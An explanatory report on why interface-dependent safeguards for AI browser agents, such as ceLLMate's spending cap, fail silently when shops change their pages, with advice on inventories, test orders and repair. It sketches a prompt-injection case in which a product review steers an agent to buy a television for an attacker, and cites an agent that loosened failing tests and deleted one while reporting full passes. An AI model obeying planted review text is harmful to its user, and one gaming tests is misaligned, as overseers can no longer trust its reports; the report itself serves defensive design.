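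Facebook made that change on purpose, to protect desktop advertising worth around $1 billion a quarter. A shop has no such reason to defeat a customer's spending cap, so most changes that break one will be accidents. But users can see when an ad blocker has failed because the ads appear on the screen, while a checkout page looks the same whether or not a cap is working.

### A 50-dollar cap that reads the tax

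The sitemap that Meng and colleagues published for Amazon makes it possible to follow one such accident in detail. It finds the order total with this selector:

```css
#subtotals-marketplace-table li:nth-child(4) .order-summary-line-definition
```

The middle part, `li:nth-child(4)`, picks the fourth line of the order summary. The following example is hypothetical, with illustrative amounts, and nobody has reported it from Amazon. The user has set a $50 cap. On the first order, the fourth line is the total. The second order is the same except for a promotion, which the shop lists on a new third line. The promotion doesn't reduce the taxed amount.

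| Line | First order | With a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Items: 61.00 | Items: 61.00 |
| 2 | Shipping: 5.00 | Shipping: 5.00 |
| 3 | Tax: 5.28 | Promotion: −5.00 |
| 4 | **Total: 71.28** | **Tax: 5.28** |
| 5 | | Total: 66.28 |

ceLLMate reads 71.28 on the first order and blocks it. On the second it reads 5.28, which is below the cap, and the order for 66.28 goes through.

The cap now limits the tax instead of the total. At the 8% rate in this example, 50 dollars of tax corresponds to 625 dollars of goods and shipping, so the agent could spend more than twelve times what the user intended. A wrong match is likely to make the cap too loose because the other lines of an order summary are mostly parts of the total, and so usually smaller than it. A rule that set a minimum, such as "sell only for at least 50 dollars", would tend to fail closed for the same reason.

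A developer who tested the cap with an ordinary order would find that it worked, because the fault appears only when there is a promotion. An attacker could also trigger the fault. Meng and colleagues consider attackers who can write product reviews but don't control the shop. Their example is a review that tells the agent to buy a 56-inch television and send it to the attacker's address. If the review also supplied a promotion code, a television for 600 dollars with 5 dollars of shipping would carry 48.40 dollars of tax and pass the cap. But a second rule in their example forbids changes to the delivery address. That rule applies to requests and doesn't depend on the order summary, so the television would still go to the user.

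### When the search finds no total

Suppose instead that the shop offers free shipping and leaves out the shipping line. The total moves up to third place, there is no fourth line, and the selector finds nothing. What happens next depends on how the developer wrote the comparison. In JavaScript, the language of browser extensions, there are two obvious ways:

```javascript
// Version A: allow if at most 50
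if (total <= 50) { allowOrder(); } else { blockOrder(); }

// Version B: block if over 50
if (total > 50) { blockOrder(); } else { allowOrder(); }
```

The versions agree about every real number but not about missing ones.

| Content of `total` | How it might arise | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.28 | The search worked | blocks | blocks |
| `null` | The browser's search command found no element | allows | allows |
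| `undefined` | No code ever set the value | blocks | allows |
| `NaN` ("not a number") | The code tried to convert "Calculating..." into a number | blocks | allows |
| Empty text | The element exists, but the page hasn't filled it in | allows | allows |

In these comparisons, JavaScript treats `null` and empty text as 0, which is at most 50. It converts `undefined` to `NaN`, and any such comparison with `NaN` is false. When the value is `undefined`, version A therefore blocks the order, while version B, which blocks only when its comparison is true, allows it.

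A missing value can also change when one program passes it to another. Programs often do this using JSON, a text format that has no way to write `NaN`, so JavaScript's standard converter writes `null` instead. If one script read "Calculating...", turned it into `NaN` and passed it on as JSON, version A in the next script would receive `null` and allow the order.

ceLLMate avoids most of this. Its cap uses the "at most" form and first checks the type of both amounts, which should rule out `null`, `undefined` and empty text. But a type check can't detect the tax in the constructed case, because 5.28 is a perfectly good number. Nor can it detect a number that the code has cut short. JavaScript's `parseFloat` command reads text up to the first character that can't belong to a number. If a shop began to write "1,071.28" where it used to write "1071.28", code that relied on `parseFloat` would read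 the total as 1.

Python stops with an error in some of these cases, for instance when Selenium finds no element, but the developer still decides what the error does to the order:

```python
try:
    check_total()
except Exception:
    pass
place_order()
```

The `except` lines discard any error from the check, so the agent places the order whether or not the check ran. A developer might add them after slow pages repeatedly stop the agent.

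### A total from a moment ago

A selector can also find the right element and still give an old value. ceLLMate compares the cap with a saved copy of the total, and if the agent acts quickly, that copy may not include its last change. With a cap of 50 dollars, that could go as follows:

1. The checkout page shows one coffee maker and a total of 32 dollars, and ceLLMate saves the 32.
2. The agent changes the quantity to two.
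3. The browser sends the new quantity to the shop, but the page still shows 32 dollars.
4. The agent clicks "Place order". ceLLMate compares the saved 32 dollars with the cap and allows the order.
5. The shop, which has already recorded the second coffee maker, charges 64 dollars.

ceLLMate's protection against this is the program that slows down rapid actions. It holds back each new action until the effects of the last one have settled, which Meng and colleagues call a "browser lockout". To know when that is, it relies on a list, written by the site's developers, of requests that must finish before the agent may continue. ceLLMate's extension watches for the server's responses to those requests and then releases the next action.

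The lockout has to be kept up to date. If the shop changed the address that receives new quantities and nobody updated the list, the software would no longer wait and the race would return. A response may also arrive slightly before the page redraws the total, so the lockout has to wait for the page as well. Meng and colleagues also assume that only the agent is acting. If the user adds something to the same basket on a phone, the agent's page may still show the old total.

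A saved value can also remain after the selector that produced it stops working. ceLLMate updates its copy whenever the script in the page sends a new value. If a redesign left that script with nothing to send, the last total could stay in place. A cap that read a total of 32 dollars last week might then read the same total for every later order, unless other code cleared it.

### Requests that the sitemap doesn't list

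ceLLMate fails in different directions depending on where the change occurs. It denies access to unrelated domains by default. An agent can reach another domain only if the user has approved it for the task or the site's developers have put it on an allowlist, as Amazon's developers would for the server that holds its product images. Within an approved site, ceLLMate also denies any listed action that no selected rule permits. But requests that the sitemap doesn't list pass without a check.

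The table applies these rules to four possible changes at a shop. The outcomes follow from the design, and Meng and colleagues did not test them.

| Change | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go to a new address on the same site | No entry matches, so the order passes without the cap | Open |
| The shop adds a "Buy again" feature with its own request | The sitemap has no entry for it, so it passes | Open |
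| The shop adds a line above the total | ceLLMate compares the wrong amount with the cap | Usually open |
| Images or payments move to a new domain | ceLLMate blocks them until somebody extends the allowlist | Closed |

Meng and colleagues write that where no suitable rule is in place, security "gracefully degrades to the status quo". The agent is then protected only by the model's own training to resist attacks, which they acknowledge may fail. They argue that ceLLMate can only improve on existing security. That is true of the software, but users may take more risks because of it. A user who believes a 50-dollar spending cap is in force may leave an agent alone with a saved credit card, and wouldn't have done so without the cap.

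ceLLMate could block unlisted requests as well, but then every harmless request would need an entry, and a site might stop working for agents whenever its developers added a feature. A compromise would be to stop only unlisted `POST` requests. But sites use `POST` for searches and usage statistics too, so some of these interruptions would still be needless.

### The cost of failing closed

Security engineers usually recommend denying access by default, but this can be unsafe when an agent is in the middle of a task. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, reasons that if a system grants access only to those with permission, a user who fails to get permission has no access, which is a safe state. But suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight to another day. The agent cancels the old booking, and then a safeguard blocks the new one because it can't find the price on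 the redesigned payment page, leaving the user without a flight.

Delay can do harm even if the agent hasn't changed anything. Meng and colleagues describe a rule for Airbnb that compares the dates and place of a reservation with the user's request. If the site started writing "17 May" as "17/05", a simple comparison would fail and the rule would block a correct booking, and the user might lose the last available apartment.

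Denying by default also blocks some tasks on sites that haven't changed, because a language model chooses which domains the agent may visit and sometimes chooses wrongly. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 205 tasks that each named one website. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right one every time, but GPT-5.1 got 14 wrong (7%), often by leaving out a site the task required. It once omitted `kohls.com` from a task that involved a product page at Kohl's, a department store. The user reviews the choice before the agent starts and can correct it, though this takes some attention.

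Asking the user often disrupts work less than blocking, since the agent can carry on as soon as the user answers. If the safeguard can't find the order total, someone whose agent places two orders a week gets two extra questions a week until the safeguard works again. An office agent that places 200 orders a day would produce 200 questions a day, and employees would soon approve them without reading, much as engineers dismiss failures in flaky tests.

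If the software also takes the amount in its question from the same broken selector, the user in the constructed case would be asked to approve an order for $5.28 and would have no reason to refuse. A screenshot of the checkout page would show the real total.

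## The upkeep that interface-dependent safeguards need

A broken block rule gives no error message, so the company or team that runs the safeguard has to look for the failure. Companies have published little about how they do this for AI agents, so most available lessons come from browser tests, RPA bots and older web security measures.

### An inventory with owners

An operator needs a list of every element, address and value that its safeguards read. For the small checkout page used earlier, the entry for a spending cap could look like this:

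| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Order total, in dollars |
| Page | Any address under `/checkout/` |
| Locator | `#order-total` |
| Rule that uses it | Block orders over $50 |
| If nothing matches | Block the order and ask the user |
| Owner | Purchasing systems team |
| Last successful check | 6 October 2026 |

Two existing designs hold part of this information, but neither records an owner. ceLLMate's sitemap stores the page, the selector and the expected type of each value it reads. Joseph's self-healing tool has a registry of named elements. Its entry for an "add to bag" button lists three test IDs, two accessible names, three CSS class fragments and two visible labels that a shop might use.

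Some evidence suggests that a missing inventory causes trouble for bots. In the audit of the US General Services Administration, seven of 16 security plans did not mention the bots that used those systems. Web security offers a closer parallel. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a website's instruction to browsers about where its pages may load scripts and other content from. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* examined 170,057 such policies in June 2026 and found that 46.8% still contained `unsafe-inline`, a setting that usually lets any script written into the page run, which defeats much of the policy's purpose. To remove the setting safely, a site's developers have to know every such script on every page, and a wrong guess breaks the site. The difficulty of listing these scripts is a plausible reason that so many policies keep the setting, though Report URI, which gives this explanation,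 sells tools for building the list.

The argument for naming an owner is based on people's experience. Daase and colleagues, who combined a literature review with three interviews, list missing ownership and vague responsibilities among the causes of poorly run RPA projects. One interviewee described three support arrangements: a separate team that tries to resolve problems before involving the developers, a trained team at the client, or the developers themselves. Any of these could work for a safeguard if the owner can see the logs. At the General Services Administration, the responsible employees could not see them.

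Some rules need upkeep from two parties. In ceLLMate, a company's administrator can write a rule about the action `PlaceOrder`, while the shop's developers maintain the sitemap that defines that action. If the developers renamed it `SubmitOrder`, the administrator's rule would refer to an action that no longer existed, and ceLLMate would block every order because no rule would permit the new action.

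### Testing a rule with a forbidden action

Checking that a locator still finds something is not enough. Kluge and Stocco give the example of a selector for a button that starts a phone call, the second item in a website's top bar. On a later version of the site, the same selector finds a "Support" button. A better check attempts the action that the rule forbids. For a cap of 50 dollars, it could work as follows:

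1. A script fills the basket of a test account with $47 of goods. Shipping costs $5 and tax $4.16, so the total is $56.16.
2. The script clicks "Place order".
3. A second block, placed after the safeguard, stops every order from the test account, so a broken cap doesn't cost any money.
4. The check passes only if the safeguard's log shows that it read $56.16 and refused the order.

The check has to use the log because a script that never reached the button wouldn't place an order either. If the log records only the decision, the amounts matter too. A cap that had started to use the price of the goods would allow an order with $47 of goods, and the check would correctly fail. With $61 of goods, the same broken cap would still refuse the order, and the check would pass. The operator also needs a test order below the cap, which the safeguard should allow, because a safeguard that blocked everything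 would pass the first test.

The need for such checks follows from how block rules work, not from an analogy with browser tests. Meng and colleagues ran 12 attack scripts on GitLab, which shows that the method is practical, and an operator could run similar scripts every day. Nobody appears to have measured how many failures a daily run would catch, so any estimate of that number rests on the analogy.

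On an outside website, the operator may not be allowed to run scripts, or the site may detect and block them. The operator can still compare the total that the cap read with the amount later charged to the card. In the earlier example, where the cap read the tax, the two figures would be $5.28 and $66.28. This check catches the fault only after the order has gone through, but it doesn't depend on the shop's page.

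The operator should also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Somebody has to repair the rule, and until then the agent needs a default, such as asking the user. Somebody should also review what the agent has done since the last successful check, which means one day's orders if checks run daily but could mean thousands if they run monthly. Daase and colleagues' French interviewee described a similar routine for repairing broken bots, which shows that firms work this way but not that it shortens outages.

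### How long a test result stays valid

A successful check becomes weaker evidence as the page changes. If 2% of rules break each month, the chance that a rule still works *t* months after its last check is 0.98^*t*, or 98% after one month, 89% after six and 78% after a year. An operator who wants to be 99% sure that a rule works has to check it about every 15 days, or about every two and a half months to be 95% sure. A rule that depends on five elements needs checking about five times as often as one that depends on a single element.

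Browser tests provide direct evidence for such expiry dates. Only 22 of the 120 tests that Zhang and colleagues repaired still passed about six months later. For a classifier that judges the risk of a click, any expiry date is a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly its accuracy declines as websites change. Three months might be a reasonable start for a classifier that guards payments.

A test result for a classifier, or for a model that selects rules, should also expire early if the operator changes the model or its instructions. On Meng and colleagues' shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right rules and price limits in 31 of 32 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26. An operator who replaced one with the other would have to test again.

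### A budget for 200 rules

Suppose an operator has 200 rules that each depend on one page element, and 2% of them break each month, which is close to the 1.9% estimated earlier from Zhang and colleagues' tests. Four rules then break in an average month. The number out of action at any time is:

```
rules out of action = rules × monthly break rate × days broken / 30
```

If each rule stays broken for 14 days, the average number of broken rules at any time is 200 × 0.02 × 14 / 30, or about 1.9. If each stays broken for one day, the average is about 0.13. Assuming that rules break independently, at least one would be broken 85% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

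Two hundred is a plausible number for a large application. Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate with sitemaps of 100, 200 and 300 entries because GitLab documents about 190 commands in its API. But most of those entries describe requests instead of page elements, so they would probably break less often.

The table shows how many of the 200 rules are not working, on average, at other break rates. Kluge and Stocco's benchmark of popular homepages implies a rate of roughly 5%.

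| Monthly break rate | Breaks per month | Broken for 1 day | Broken for 7 days | Broken for 14 days | Broken for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2% | 4 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 10 |

Even at 5%, an operator who repairs rules within a day has fewer out of action than one who faces a 1% rate and takes a week. The website's developers largely determine the break rate, but the operator decides how often to look. If a check runs at fixed intervals, a break goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. With one day for the repair and four breaks a month, the results are:

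| Check | Average days broken | Rules out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Weekly | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Monthly | 16 | 2.1 |
| None for a year | Until somebody notices | 43 by the end of the year |

Breaks come in clusters, which these averages don't show. A redesigned checkout could disable 20 rules at once, and the person who usually repairs one a week would need much longer than a day to fix them all.

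Four repairs a month take two hours at half an hour each, the figure assumed earlier for tests. False alarms can take far longer. Daily checks of 200 rules make 6,000 checks a month, and if 2% fail when nothing is broken, somebody has to look into 120 false alarms to find four real breaks. At ten minutes each, that takes 20 hours. With one automatic retry, about 2.4 false alarms a month would remain if the runs were independent, though there would probably be more in practice. Retries are safe here because a rule that no longer matches its element fails every time.

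Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 20% of testing effort for maintenance, which is 24 to 32 hours a month for one person working 160 hours. The 200 rules would need less than three hours a month with retries and about 22 without. The percentage is advice about tests, not a measurement, so an operator could start with it and replace it with a figure from its own records after a few months.

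### Healing, review or blocking

An operator could shorten outages further by letting the safeguard repair itself. Joseph's tool replaces a broken locator in about three to five seconds, so with four breaks a month the safeguard would be down for less than half a minute in total. If a broken rule would otherwise fail open, a repair that is usually right is better than no rule.

But a wrong repair ends the search for the fault, just as a correct one does. The fairer of the success rates that Kluge and Stocco measured on versions four months apart was 96.4%. At that rate, about 1.7 of 48 repairs a year would settle on the wrong element, and if nobody checked them, that many rules would be reading the wrong thing by the end of the year. That is nearly as many as in the 14-day case, but the operator's records would list all 200 rules as working. At the 83.1% that they measured over longer intervals,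 the number would be about eight.

A healer also wouldn't react to wrong matches. At the 4% or 5% share that Stocco and colleagues found in browser tests, the 200 rules would produce about two a year.

A language model that is allowed to edit a rule can do more harm than one that only replaces a locator. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that kept rewriting failing tests until they passed. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth attempt, the agent changed it to accept any value that JavaScript counts as true, which includes every number except zero and `NaN`. In another suite, it removed a navigation test that it couldn't repair and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. The study attributes this to the lack of any model of what a test should check, and recommends human approval whenever an agent changes a condition or the set of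 tests. A spending cap repaired in this way might check only that the order has a total. Software that repairs safeguards should therefore be able to propose a new locator but not change the limit, the comparison or the list of rules.

The main alternatives to automatic repair are human review and blocking:

| Approach | What happens after a break | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic repair | The rule works again within seconds | A wrong repair can go unnoticed for months |
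| Repair with human review | Software proposes a new locator, and a person accepts or rejects it | Reviewers may approve out of habit |
| Blocking until repaired | The agent can't take the action until a person has repaired the rule | Users lose the function and may switch the safeguard off |

For payments and deletions, blocking and review work well together. When the safeguard detects the break, it blocks the action, and software proposes a replacement locator. The operator then runs the forbidden test order against the proposal, and a person compares the old element with the new one before the rule goes back into use. Four reviews a month are few enough for a reviewer to take each one seriously. The agent could also look up the latest check before starting a task, so that it doesn't cancel a flight when it can't book the new one.

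Asking the user is a milder form of blocking, and a safeguard with narrower criteria asks fewer questions. In Iqbal's test of INTACT on 1,091 ordinary tasks, 10.1% of the planned steps involved another company's content, but only 2.1% also had an irreversible effect outside the browser. Likewise, if a spending cap breaks, the safeguard should ask about orders, not every click.

Automatic repair is safer for a block rule if it can only widen the rule. A healer normally replaces the old locator with the best match, but a block rule could instead stop a click that matches any of several signs, such as the old test ID, the words "Delete account" or the words "Close account". Joseph's registry already stores such alternatives, although his tool stops at the first one that works. If the block rule matched the wrong button, it would block a harmless action, which the user would notice. The same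 method would be dangerous for an allowlist, where each extra match permits another action.

### Attributes supplied by the website

A locator would need fewer repairs if the website promised to keep something stable for it. Meng and colleagues propose that shops mark the order total like this:

```html
<span sitemap-id="cart-total">$42.00</span>
```

The safeguard would then use the selector `[sitemap-id="cart-total"]`, which would still work after a layout change or an extra line in the order summary. Meng and colleagues expect developers to cooperate because they already maintain similar information, such as Content Security Policies and the files that specify which pages search engines should visit. They also argue that a site protected against hijacked agents would attract more users.

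Even `data-testid` attributes sometimes changed on the sites Zhang and colleagues tested, and other sites had no such attributes and generated new IDs automatically. An attribute lasts only if someone who works on the website notices when it disappears. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers require stable attributes on interactive elements and assess how an interface change will affect tests before releasing it. A company can enforce this in its own applications, where a missing `sitemap-id` could stop a release just as a failing test does, but a customer can't enforce it on an outside shop's website.

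An attribute can also stay in place while its meaning changes. Suppose a shop marks its total as `cart-total` and later adds delivery charges on a separate line below it. The selector still finds `cart-total`, but the number now leaves out delivery, so the cap can allow orders that exceed it. The test order with the known total would still be necessary to catch this.

Iqbal argues against depending on website owners because they adopt even established security measures slowly and incompletely, and gives Content Security Policy as an example. Adoption figures support this. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Weissbacher and colleagues in which only 815 of the million most popular sites enforced such a policy. The *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, reports that adoption rose from 18.5% of sites in 2024 to 21.9% in 2025. Report URI found policies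 on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites, or 21%.

Many of these policies are weak. Web Almanac reports `unsafe-inline` in 92% of those that control scripts. Report URI's figure is much lower, at 46.8%, probably because it covers all policies, including many that don't control scripts. Web Almanac also notes that browsers sometimes ignore `unsafe-inline`, so 92% overstates the number of ineffective policies.

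Encryption spread much further. Meng and colleagues say it took about two decades to reach most websites, and Report URI now finds it on 80.3% of the popular sites that responded. Report URI credits browsers, hosting companies and other providers that made encryption the default. It found the same pattern with a setting that asks browsers to report network errors. Around 12,000 sites used it in 2020 and 289,021 do now. About 97% of those send their reports to Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites and turned the setting on for these sites.

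Something similar could happen with order totals if the companies that supply checkout software to many shops added the attribute to their standard page. One decision would then cover thousands of shops. If each shop had to add the attribute separately, most would probably still lack it after ten years, judging by the history of Content Security Policy.

Until then, operators will mostly have to maintain their own locators, but they could share the work. Meng and colleagues mention EasyList, the ad-blocking list, as a model for outside maintainers. If 50 companies used the same list of checkout locators, one repair would fix a broken locator for all of them. Because a wrong repair would also reach all 50, each company would need to run its own test order after every update.
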